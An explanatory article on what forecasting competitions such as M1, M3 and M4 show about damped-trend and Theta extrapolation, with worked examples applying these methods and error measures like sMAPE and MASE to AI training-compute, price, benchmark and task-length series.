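# What forecasting competitions imply for extrapolating AI compute, cost and capability trends

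## What forecasting competitions test, and the AI series people extrapolate

In a forecasting competition, many methods predict the same time series and an organiser scores them on data the contestants have not seen. The best known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s and which are now in their sixth round. Their data come mostly from business and economics, and include sales, output, population and share prices. People who forecast artificial intelligence do a similar job when they take a record of past growth, such as growth in the computing power used to train models, and extend it several years.

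Competition forecasters and AI forecasters tend to extrapolate growth differently. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists "dampen trends/growth rates" first among its five principles, which means reducing the growth rate the further ahead a forecast reaches. AI forecasters mostly hold the growth rate constant, and some restart the calculation when the pace seems to have changed.

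A hypothetical example shows how much a forecast depends on the extrapolation method. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows sixteenfold a year for three years, then fourfold a year for three more. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the logarithms of all seven yearly values gets growth of eightfold a year, which multiplies compute by 32,768 over the next five years. A forecaster who damps the trend starts from the same eightfold growth, or three doublings a year, but reduces the number of doublings by a fifth each year, to 2.4 in the first year, 1.92 in the second, and so on. Compute then grows by a factor of about 270 over the five years. A forecaster who looks for breakpoints concludes that the growth rate changed halfway through the record, drops the earlier data and projects fourfold growth a year, which multiplies compute by 1,024.

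The highest answer is about 120 times the lowest, even though all of them rest on a correct reading of the data. Choosing between them requires evidence of how well such rules predict series whose later values are known. Little such evidence exists for AI so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses.

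### How a competition works

In the M4 competition, for example, the organisers split each of 100,000 series in two, gave contestants the earlier part and withheld the later part. The split point is the forecast origin, and the distance past it is the forecast horizon. According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition*, entries closed on 31 May 2018 and the test data was released on 4 July, so contestants could not see it before submitting. The organisers then measured each method's error on each series and averaged the errors into one score. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, compared 61 methods this way.

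The series had no names or dates, so contestants couldn't look up what had happened next. Castle and colleagues, who entered M4 themselves, point out that this also prevented contestants from using knowledge of the subject. A contestant might learn that a series belonged to "industry", but not which industry or which decade.

Competitions use many series to reduce the role of luck. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) write in *The future of forecasting competitions* that a contestant who chose at random would have practically no chance of winning a contest the size of M4. Some luck remains because most M competitions used a single forecast origin per series, and one stretch of time may be unrepresentative. When Castle and colleagues moved the origin back through the last twelve observations of the yearly series, the ranking of methods could change from one stretch to another, and the results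 were about as variable with M4's 23,000 yearly series as with M3's 645.

| Competition | Series | Kinds of data | Forecast horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | Company, industry, macroeconomic, demographic | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months |
| M2 (1993) | 29 | 23 company series, 6 macroeconomic | 15 months or 5 quarters |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | As M1, plus finance and other | 6 years, 8 quarters, 18 months or 8 periods |
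| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | As M3, with weekly, daily and hourly series added | 6 years, 8 quarters, 18 months, 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Daily unit sales at Walmart | 28 days |
| M6 (2022–23) | 100 | 50 US stocks, 50 exchange-traded funds | 4 weeks, in 12 rounds |

The six competitions differ in design. *The M2-competition* (1993) describes a test of judgment in which five forecasters could ask the companies for inside information, then received the new figures a year later and forecast again. M5 covered 42,840 series, of which 30,490 each tracked one of 3,049 products in one of ten stores, and the rest were totals of these. Teams forecast two hidden 28-day periods. According to *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), they saw their scores on the first period and could revise, but the final ranking was based on the second,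 for which they got no feedback. In M6, teams forecast relative performance instead of future values. They gave the probability that an asset's return would fall in each fifth of the ranking of all 100 assets, according to *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023).

Evidence about growth over several years therefore has to come from M1, M3 and M4, and mainly from their yearly series. M1 has 181 of these, M3 has 645 and M4 has 23,000, all with forecasts up to six years ahead. The series are short, with a median of 15 observations in M1, 19 in M3 and 29 in M4, so AI series are not unusual just because they have few observations.

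### Simple forecasts and ways to score them

The simplest forecast repeats the last observed value at every forecast horizon. Competitions call this no-change forecast "naive" and use it as a benchmark, because a method less accurate than it has added nothing. The drift forecast starts from the last value and adds the average past step for each period ahead. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the values in between don't affect it. For the values 10, 13, 14, 19, the drift is 3, and the next two forecasts are 22 and 25.

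Straight-line extrapolation of an AI series does much the same with logarithms, where a constant step means a constant growth factor. If the last value is y and the yearly factor is g, the forecast h years ahead is y × g^h. Forecasters often estimate g by regression on all the points instead of from only the first and last. The regression line need not pass through the last point. In the invented compute record above, it ends 2.4 times higher than the last actual value, so anyone who extends the line itself, and not only its slope, starts with an error of that size.

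M4 scored forecasts with two error measures. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each miss by the average of forecast and outcome, then averages over the forecast horizon:

sMAPE = average of 100 × |outcome − forecast| ÷ ((|outcome| + |forecast|) ÷ 2)

If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 120 scores 18.2 and a forecast of 80 scores 22.2. Both miss by 20, but the high forecast gets the lower, and so better, score, a known flaw that Castle and colleagues also derive. The measure is also awkward for fast-growing series because it cannot exceed 200 for positive quantities. A forecast ten times too high scores 164, and one a hundred times too high scores only 196.

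Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) because the older measures can become infinite or undefined in common situations. MASE divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average size of the past changes in the same series. If the past values are 10, 12, 14 and 16, the average change is 2, so a forecast of 18 for an outcome of 21 misses by 3 and has a MASE of 1.5. For seasonal data, the past changes are measured between the same season in consecutive years.

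Exponential growth distorts this scaling. If a series doubles every period, the no-change forecast for the next value has a MASE of 4.3 with five past values (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) and 8.0 with nine, although the forecast is too low by a factor of two in both cases. The MASE rises because a longer record includes more of the small early changes. Castle and colleagues show that for series with steady percentage growth, the expected MASE of a no-change forecast rises roughly in proportion to the length of the record.

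Log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of forecast and outcome, avoids the problem by comparing ratios. A forecast of 4 × 10^25 operations for an outcome of 10^25 has a log error of 0.6, and a miss by a factor of ten in either direction has a log error of 1.

The choice of error measure can decide whether damping looks better or worse. Suppose compute in the invented example turns out to grow about 2,965-fold over the five years. The straight-line forecast is then eleven times too high and the damped forecast eleven times too low. At that single date, the two forecasts have the same log error and the same sMAPE. But the straight-line forecast's MASE is eleven times larger, because in absolute terms an overshoot by a factor of eleven is a much bigger error than an undershoot by the same factor. M4 ranked its entries by a blend of sMAPE and MASE, each relative to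 the error of a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. The measures seldom disagree this much for series that grow a few per cent a year, but for AI series a conclusion about damping means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

A doubling time is another way to state a growth factor, and AI writers use both. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months, so growth of 5 times a year means a doubling time of about 5.2 months. Small differences in doubling time compound. Over three years, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives a factor of roughly 1,500, while one of 5.2 months gives roughly 125. Falling prices have a halving time instead, and a price that drops to a tenth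 each year halves every 3.6 months.

### Four AI series

The organisers of the early competitions wanted variety. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, filled quotas for M1 so that it covered many sources, dates and kinds of data, though they did not draw a random sample. People plot AI series, by contrast, because those series have grown steeply. Part of that growth may be a lucky run, which would be a reason to damp the forecast trend, or it may have a durable cause, which would be a reason not to. The use of a logarithmic scale does not distinguish AI series from competition series. Castle and colleagues used logs rather than plain values for about 97% of M4's yearly series, although they had tilted their selection rule towards logs.

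Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. Each data point is one model at its release date. Developers often don't publish the figure, so analysts estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For standard language models, they can also use the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By this rule, a model with 10^11 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of models, has estimates for several hundred models, but at most a few dozen of them set a compute record when they were released. Unlike a typical competition series, which has one recorded value per month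 or year, this series consists of estimates at irregular dates. A line through the record-setting models also can't fall, because it leaves out any model that used less compute than the previous record.

The price series tracks the lowest price of a fixed level of ability. An analyst picks a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score, then records the lowest price, usually in dollars per million tokens, at which any model on sale reaches that score. Each new low adds a data point. Each combination of benchmark and score has its own series, often with ten points or fewer. A sales series in M5 follows the same product from day to day, but here the product changes at each point, and analysts don't have to record a price rise while the older, cheaper offer is still available. The price per token also differs from the price of a finished task because models vary in how much text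 they produce to reach an answer.

Each data point in a benchmark series is one model's score on one test, generally the percentage of questions it answers correctly. A popular test collects scores from dozens and sometimes hundreds of models, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Most competition series have no upper limit close to their current values, whereas a benchmark score of 60% cannot double. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Its zero point is a convention, like that of a temperature scale, so percentage errors such as sMAPE are meaningless for it. MASE still works, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change it.

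The task-length data come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection and has an agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and uses the curve to find the task length at which that chance is 50%. Each data point is this estimated length for one model, and its margin of error widens when the agent succeeds at nearly every task. There are a few dozen points at most, starting with models from 2019. Older points can change when METR revises its tasks or its fitting method, whereas the past values in the series that M4's contestants forecast were fixed.

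## How a damped trend works

Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie designed the standard method for damping a trend in the early 1980s. Gardner recalls in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015) that he was then directing operations analysis for the US Navy and worried that forecasts of demand for spare parts were too high. In the recent M1 competition, methods that extended a straight line had also typically overshot the data at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie responded in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) by adding one parameter, φ, to a method Charles Holt had devised in the 1950s.

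### The equations

Holt's method is a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past observations and gives older ones less and less weight. It keeps two running estimates. The level is where the series stands now, with some of the noise smoothed out, and the trend is its current step per period. Each new observation updates both, and two weights between 0 and 1 set how strongly: α for the level and β for the trend. Gardner and McKenzie multiply the old trend by φ wherever it appears:

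new level = α × new value + (1 − α) × (old level + φ × old trend)

new trend = β × (new level − old level) + (1 − β) × φ × old trend

forecast h periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

Suppose the level is 10, the trend is 2, φ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4. The forecast for the next period is 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8. If the actual value is 13.8, the new level is halfway between the forecast and the actual value, at 12.8. The level has risen by 2.8, and the new trend is a weighted average of that rise and the old damped trend of 1.8, which is 0.4 × 2.8 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 2.2. From the new level, the forecasts rise by 1.98 in the next period, 1.78 in the one after, then 1.60, and so on.

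These steps never reach zero, but their sum is finite. The series φ + φ² + φ³ + … adds up to φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 when φ is 0.9, so the forecasts in the example flatten out towards 12.8 + 9 × 2.2 = 32.6. *7.2 Trend methods*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, gives the limit for any φ between 0 and 1 as the level plus φ/(1 − φ) times the trend.

With φ = 0, the forecast has no trend and stays at the current level at every horizon. If α is also 1, the level is the last value, which gives the no-change forecast. With φ = 1, the equations are Holt's again and the forecast is a straight line. A φ above 1 makes each step larger than the one before, which Gardner and McKenzie thought too dangerous for automatic forecasting. The textbook usually keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because below 0.8 the damping is very strong, and above 0.98 it is hard to tell from no damping.

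How strongly a given φ damps a trend depends on the period it applies to. A φ of 0.98 per month leaves 78% of the trend after a year, so it damps about as much as a φ of 0.78 per year, even though 0.98 looks like almost no damping.

### φ as the chance that a trend survives

For 25 years, the main justification for the method was its record of accuracy. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) then explained in theory when it gives the best forecast. The paper started from an idea of Robert Brown, who had developed exponential smoothing for the Navy. Brown's idea was that a series keeps roughly the same trend for a while, and then the trend changes, smoothly or suddenly.

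McKenzie and Gardner's model treats φ as a probability instead of a fixed multiplier. In each period, the old trend continues unchanged with probability φ or disappears with probability 1 − φ. Today's trend therefore has a φ^h chance of surviving h periods, and its expected contribution to growth in that period is φ^h times the trend. Adding up the periods gives (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend, which is the damped forecast. They show that the damped trend minimises the mean squared error whether the trend decays gradually or breaks at random dates. The value of φ is the same in both models, though the smoothing weights differ.

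*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) describes two versions of the model, which differ in what follows a break. In the simple version, the trend is constant until a random date and zero from then on. This version applies when β is 0, meaning that new observations don't revise the trend. In the other version, each break brings a new slope drawn at random from a distribution with an average of zero, so the forecast is the same as in the simple version.

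With this switch, a trend lasts another φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, and Gardner uses this mean run to measure the risk of extrapolating. The mean run is nine periods at φ = 0.9, four at φ = 0.8 and one at φ = 0.5, where he considers it foolish to extrapolate any trend. As a damped forecast extends further ahead, its total growth approaches a limit equal to the current trend per period multiplied by the mean run.

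Before developing the theory, its authors saw the straight line as a sound description that must eventually break down, and their damping method as protection at long forecast horizons. The theory led them to conclude by 2010 that trends with random breaks were closer to how most series behave, and that a straight line approximated such trends well only over short horizons.

### Five years of compute growth

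Suppose the compute used in the largest training run has grown fivefold a year, and we want to forecast its growth over the next five years. On a logarithmic scale, the trend is one fivefold step a year, and damping multiplies the step by another factor of φ each year. With φ = 0.9, the five steps add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 = 3.69 instead of 5, so the forecast is that compute will grow by a factor of 5^3.69, or about 377.

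| Years ahead | Straight line (φ = 1) | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 4.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 51 | 23 |
| 4 | 625 | 146 | 45 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 377 | 76 |
| Limit | None | About 2 million | 625 |

With φ = 0.8, the forecast never exceeds 625 times the starting level, which the straight line reaches after four years. Even with φ = 0.9, the five-year forecast is only about an eighth of the straight line's.

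Gardner (2005) notes in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field, that some later versions of the method leave the first step undamped and start shrinking the trend from the second. With φ = 0.9, that raises the five-year forecast from 377 to about 730 times the starting level.

The choice of scale matters far more. Damping the raw values of an exponential series is much harsher than damping their logarithms, because the raw trend is a fixed amount per year rather than a fixed growth rate. If compute rose from 20 units to 100 in the past year, the raw trend is 80 units a year. With φ = 0.9, damping the raw values gives a five-year forecast of about 395 units, or four times the current value, while damping the logarithms gives 377 times the current value. Even without damping, the raw trend reaches only 500 units after five years.

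Taylor's *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003) describes a method similar to damping a trend in logarithms. The method smooths the ratio between successive levels instead of the difference, and then damps the growth rate. Gardner's review called it the most important practical advance of the preceding two decades, but OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* leaves out multiplicative trends because they tend to forecast poorly.

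### What the damped figure averages

A forecast of 377 times looks like a prediction that growth will slow a little every year. In the version of the model where a broken trend drops to zero, it is an average over six possible histories, and in none of them does growth slow gradually. With φ = 0.9, and ignoring noise, they are:

| Years of growth before the break | Probability | Total growth after five years |
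|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | None |
| 1 | 0.09 | 5 times |
| 2 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 625 |
| 5 (no break) | 0.59 | 3,125 |

Growth lasts 3.69 years on average, which gives the factor of 377, but compute does not grow 377-fold in any of these histories. The most likely outcome is undamped growth for all five years, with a probability of 0.9^5 = 0.59. At φ = 0.8 this is still the most likely of the six outcomes, but its probability falls to 0.33, so a break within five years is about twice as likely as no break.

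So damping is a hedge against a break, and a forecaster can damp a trend while believing that growth will probably continue at full speed. The damped line is also the best forecast if growth really does fade by a tenth each year, so readers can't tell from the line alone whether the forecaster expects gradual fading or is allowing for a break. They can tell from the prediction intervals, which McKenzie and Gardner point out should be much wider if breaks are random. In the example, gradual fading would put compute near 377 times its present value, apart from noise, while random breaks could leave it anywhere from its present value to 3,125 times that.

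Whether the hedge is worthwhile depends on how the forecaster measures errors. A forecast of 377 times minimises the average squared log error. The average absolute log error is smallest at the median outcome, which is 3,125 times because the undamped history has more than half the probability. By that measure, the straight line remains the best forecast for up to six years ahead, even for someone who is certain that φ is 0.9. A forecaster who needs the expected quantity of compute, for instance to plan electricity supply, would average the raw outcomes, which gives about 1,900 times because the undamped history dominates the average.

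The model's assumption about what follows a break is more doubtful for AI series, because growth in training compute might slow without stopping. If a break cut annual growth from fivefold to twofold, the same calculation would give about 940 times instead of 377. The forecaster should then damp the trend towards the slower growth rate rather than zero. The variant with random new slopes doesn't solve this, since it makes a fall as likely as a rise, and a series of compute records cannot fall.

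### Estimating φ from a short record

Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 method jointly chooses the values of α, β and φ that minimize the average squared error of one-period-ahead forecasts within the fit window. Statistical software often estimates the starting level and trend at the same time, making five numbers in all. The search can end at a combination that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Gardner's 2005 review recommends running it from several starting points.

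Errors one period ahead contain little information about φ. In the compute example, the forecasts for φ = 1 and φ = 0.9 differ by a factor of only 1.17 after one year, but by a factor of 8.3 after five. If one-year forecasts typically miss by a factor of 1.6 in either direction for other reasons, a rough calculation suggests that a forecaster would need more than 30 yearly observations to detect the one-year difference reliably. Comparable data on training compute cover far fewer years.

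Short series also cause trouble for much simpler models. *12.7 Forecasting very short time series*, from the same textbook as the equations above, says that with few observations, a model with more than one or two parameters tends to forecast poorly because the estimates are so uncertain. It applies an automatic selection procedure, which chooses from a different family of models, to the 144 M1 series with fewer than 20 observations. The procedure chose a model with no parameters for 54 series and one parameter for 73. It chose three parameters, the same number as α, β and φ, for only two series.

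The estimate of φ is sensitive to the starting values used in fitting. Gardner and McKenzie (2011) fitted the M3 series twice, taking the starting level and trend first from a line through the first five observations and then from a line through the whole fit window. The estimate was exactly 1 for 29% of the yearly series with the first set of starting values and 43% with the second.

In *Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models*, Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes address the problem by adding a penalty to the fitting rule that pulls α and β towards 0 and φ towards 1. The model fitted to a short, noisy series is therefore closer to a fixed straight line. They report more accurate forecasts overall. But the pull towards an undamped trend is an assumption of the procedure, as a default φ of 0.9 would be, and the series provides little evidence for either.

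A damped trend is also hard to fit to a series of record-setting AI models. The equations assume evenly spaced observations, while records are set at irregular intervals. Gardner's review describes adjustments for this in simple smoothing and in Holt's undamped method, but a forecaster who wants a damped trend would normally convert the records to yearly values first, which leaves even fewer points. A more serious problem is that if growth stops, no new model sets a record, so the series gains no points. Someone who fits φ only to the records therefore sees mostly the periods in which the trend continued, and will tend to set φ too high. Taking the highest value to date at the end of each year avoids this, because a stall then appears as a repeated value.

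Even a clean yearly record is weak evidence of how often trends break. If ten years of data contain one clear break, the obvious estimate of φ is 0.9. But a φ of 0.8 would still produce one break or none in 38% of decades, and a φ of 0.97 would produce at least one break in 26%. If growth starts at fivefold a year, the five-year forecast is about 76 times the starting level when φ is 0.8 and about 1,560 times when φ is 0.97.

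## What the competitions found about damping

One short record is weak evidence about φ, but tests on thousands of series can show whether damping improves forecasts on average. In the M1, M3 and M4 competitions, damping cut the average error of a straight-line forecast by roughly a tenth or a little less.

### M1: larger gains further ahead

Gardner and McKenzie ran the first large test of damping in their 1985 paper. They applied Holt's method to all 1,001 M1 series, with and without damping, and expressed each forecast error as a percentage of the actual value.

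| Periods ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight line | Median error, damped | Median error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Overall | 16.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Damping lowered the mean error by 0.4 points one period ahead and by about 3 points at 12 and 18 periods. The median errors differ much less, and at six periods the straight line is slightly more accurate. So damping made little difference to a typical series at short horizons, and a good part of its average gain probably came from avoiding some very large errors. The error measure also favours low forecasts, because a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount.

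A period in this table can be a month, a quarter or a year. Only the monthly series have forecasts more than eight periods ahead, so the largest gains are for forecasts 12 to 18 months ahead. Gardner and McKenzie compared data frequencies in a sample of 111 series and found that the two methods were about equally accurate on the yearly ones. Fitting gave a φ below 1 for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but for only about 20% of the yearly series. Most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The sample had just 20 yearly series, so damping could have changed the forecasts for only about four.

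The choice of starting values mattered more than damping. In the original M1 results, undamped Holt had a mean error of 22.9%. The organisers had obtained its starting values by running the method backwards through the data, which often produced negative initial forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie took the starting values from a regression line instead, which alone cut the error to 18.1%. Damping reduced it by another 1.9 percentage points. Some of the apparent failure of straight-line trends in M1 therefore came from how they were fitted.

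M1's results also showed an early example of the risk in damping every trend. Rudolf Lewandowski's commercial system FORSYS damped the trend in every series, and more heavily in noisier ones. It generally had the lowest median errors in the competition, but its mean error was poor because its forecasts for some series were very far off. Gardner and McKenzie report that its long-range forecasts for series with strong trends were well below the outcomes.

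### M3 and M4: yearly series gain too

Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the M3 results in 2000, and Makridakis and colleagues published the M4 results in 2020. Both competitions included the no-change forecast, Holt's undamped method and the damped trend. They also included Theta, which halves the fitted slope, and a simple average of three smoothing forecasts (no trend, Holt's method and damped trend). The table gives each method's average sMAPE (lower is better).

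| Method | M3, all | M3, yearly | M4, all | M4, yearly | M4, quarterly | M4, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, seasonally adjusted | 15.5 | 17.9 | 13.6 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Holt, undamped | 14.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| Damped trend | 13.6 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Theta | 13.0 | 17.0 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| Average of three | 13.5 | 17.1 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 13.4 |

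Damping reduced the error of Holt's method on yearly data by about 11% in M3 and 7% in M4. In M3, straight-line forecasts of yearly data were less accurate than assuming no growth, and in M4 they were no more accurate. Both competitions included far more yearly series than the 20 in the M1 sample.

That last comparison depends on the error measure. On M4's yearly series, the no-change forecast had a MASE of 3.97, against 3.55 for Holt and 3.38 for the damped trend, so a straight line was clearly better than no trend, and damping reduced the error by a further 5%. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) reports a similar conflict from running the best methods of M1, M3 and M4 on the data of all three competitions. Simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts no trend, had won M1 on percentage error. On M3 and M4 it remained competitive with other single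 methods by percentage measures but did poorly by MASE. The damped trend beat the straight line by both measures, so whether to forecast any growth is less settled than whether to damp it.

Demographic series are by far the largest group behind the yearly averages, making up 245 of M3's 645 yearly series by the International Institute of Forecasters' count. Populations rarely grow severalfold in six years, whereas AI training compute has grown that much in two years.

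In Gardner and McKenzie's two fits of the M3 series, the procedure chose damping for 84% of all series when starting values came from the first five observations, and for 70% when they came from the whole fit window. The shares were higher for monthly series, at 93% and 78%, than for yearly ones. In about a quarter of all series, the best fit was an early trend that gradually died out. The procedure chose the φ that best fitted the past one period ahead, so these counts don't prove that damping improved the forecast in each case. The choice of damping differed between the two fits in many series, but their accuracy was nearly the same, with an average sMAPE of 13.5 for one and 13.8 for the other.

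### Theta and the halved slope

Vassilios Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos devised Theta, which had the lowest sMAPE in M3. Their description of it is complicated, but Gardner credits Hyndman and Billah with proving that it is equivalent to a simple method, which fits a straight line to the whole record and adds half the line's slope each period to an exponentially smoothed level. If the line rises by 4 a year and the level is 50, the forecasts for the next three years are 52, 54 and 56.

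Like a damped trend, Theta forecasts slower growth than the data have shown, but it halves the slope immediately and then keeps it constant. If compute has grown fivefold a year, halving the slope on a logarithmic scale leaves growth of √5, or about 2.24 times a year. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of 56, compared with 377 for a damped trend with φ = 0.9 and 3,125 for the straight line. If both methods start from the same slope, Theta's forecast stays below the damped one for 13 years and then overtakes it, because the damped forecast levels off while Theta's keeps growing.

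Nobody has explained why half should be the right proportion, as Gardner's review notes, and Castle and colleagues call the halving arbitrary. To study Theta's success, they built a simpler version that halves the average past step instead of the slope of a fitted line. It corrects the starting point with a single estimated parameter.

Gardner found Theta's M3 win peculiar, partly because the method had done much worse than the damped trend on a set of telephone-circuit series. M4 suggests that the win was not a fluke, since Theta again had a lower sMAPE than the damped trend, although the two were about level by MASE. A forecaster with one AI series therefore has evidence for reducing the trend, but no clear evidence for how to do it. In the compute example, forecasts from the two main methods differ almost sevenfold after five years.

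### Averaging forecasts

M4's benchmark for a sensible, simple method was the average of three smoothing forecasts. According to Makridakis and colleagues, sixteen methods beat it, and the winner's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than the benchmark's. The winning method, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* adds that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical forecasts.

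A simple combination of forecasts can do well. The runner-up in M4 used machine learning to weight several forecasts. When Makridakis and colleagues tested it on the three sets of competition data, it beat the other methods on nearly every measure. But a plain average of two standard automatic methods was almost as good by MASE, and easier and faster to compute.

Averaging helps because different methods make different mistakes, which partly cancel. In the M4 benchmark it also reduces the trend, since one of the three forecasts has no trend and another has a damped one. Suppose all three start from the same level of compute, growth has been fivefold a year, and φ is 0.9. Over five years, the forecast with no trend contains no fivefold increases, the one with a full trend contains 5, and the damped one contains 3.69. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 2.9 fivefold increases, or growth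 of about 106 times. The benchmark's good result is therefore further evidence for both cautious trends and averaging. Averaging several straight lines fitted to different windows of the same AI series would not reduce the trend in this way, because the combined forecast would still assume a constant growth rate.

M5 and M6 provide almost no evidence about long trends. M5's forecasts covered only 28 days. A product whose sales grow 10% a year gains about 0.7% in that time, so damping that growth hardly changes the forecast. M6's forecasts covered only how assets would rank against each other, and growth common to all the assets doesn't change their ranking.

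### Forecast intervals in M4

M4 also asked contestants for 95% intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. The organisers scored an interval by its width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, then divided by the average past change in the series, as MASE does. The penalty meant that a contestant could not win by giving narrow ranges that looked precise. If the outcome is 130, an interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440 before the division, while a wider one from 70 to 135 scores only 65 because it contains the outcome.

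Forecasting methods before M4 tended to be overconfident. Gardner reports that prediction intervals from a family of exponential smoothing models were too narrow on M1 and M3 data. In M4, the two most accurate methods also estimated uncertainty very precisely, and Makridakis and colleagues knew of no earlier methods that had done so.

This success is hard to transfer to a single AI series. Both methods learned from a large collection of series, and the 95% target applies to the collection as a whole, so a method can meet it while failing badly on the few fastest-growing series. A forecaster of training compute has no collection of similar series with known outcomes to use in checking the width of an interval.

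### From results to rules

Castle and colleagues based their five principles on their own research and the wider literature as well as M4. Besides damping, they advise forecasters to:

- average the forecasts of several methods, leaving out any bad enough to spoil the average;
- include in that average some robust methods, which recover quickly after a sudden shift;
- keep a variable in a forecasting model even if the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak;
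- update estimates as data arrive, especially after a forecast has failed.

M4 couldn't test the advice on updating, because contestants forecast each series only once. The case for updating comes from economic data, in which the level or growth rate often changes suddenly. Updating matters for AI because a damped forecast that proves too low after a year can be corrected then, rather than used for another four years.

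Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, went further and proposed being conservative as the one rule for all forecasting. They define a conservative forecast as one that agrees with everything already known about the situation and about forecasting methods, so it doesn't always predict little change. They derived 28 guidelines from this rule and looked for experiments that compared forecasts made with and without each one. They found 105 papers, of which 102 supported the guidelines, and calculated that breaking a single guideline raised the error by more than two-fifths on average.

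The evidence on trends is much thinner than those totals suggest. Four guidelines say when to modify a trend:

| When to modify the trend | Papers with evidence | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The series is variable or unstable | 8 | 12% |
| The trend conflicts with the forces acting on it | 1 | 31% |
| The forecast horizon is longer than the record | 1 | 43% |
| Short-term and long-term trends point in different directions | 0 | None measured |

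The eight papers on unstable series are not independent of the competitions, because they include the original M1 and M3 reports and Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 study, which used the same 1,001 series as the M1 report. That study compared damped and undamped forecasts across a whole collection of series, so it is direct evidence that damping improves forecasts on average but only indirect evidence that it improves them for unstable series. An earlier review by Armstrong, based on ten papers, put the gain from damping at 4.6%.

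The evidence on trends that conflict with causes comes from one paper, but it is stronger than that suggests because the paper used five data sets. Armstrong and Fred Collopy studied 20 yearly M1 series whose trends ran against the forces experts expected to act on them. Removing the trend altogether reduced the median error by 18% one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead, and their tests on four other data sets gave similar gains. There would be little reason to remove the trend from forecasts of AI compute while investment and better chips push in the same direction as the trend.

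The 43% figure comes from a study of forecasts of first-year sales of new drugs, made from 13 weeks of data. The forecasts used the average growth of similar products and beat a standard marketing model. This supports borrowing a trend from comparable cases. It has little to do with damping, since it doesn't show what happens when a forecaster shrinks a trend towards zero because the record is short.

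### Objections to the Golden Rule

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, accept the rule for the average situation but object to applying it automatically. They describe two cases where they think it fails. In one, a regression model became less accurate when they followed the recommended guideline. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, answered that the critics' own results favoured damping. In the extrapolation tests, the damped trend had beaten every other single method, and it beat the runner-up in all eight groups into which the critics had sorted their series. Damping can be the best single policy for a collection of series and still be wrong for a particular series whose features are known.

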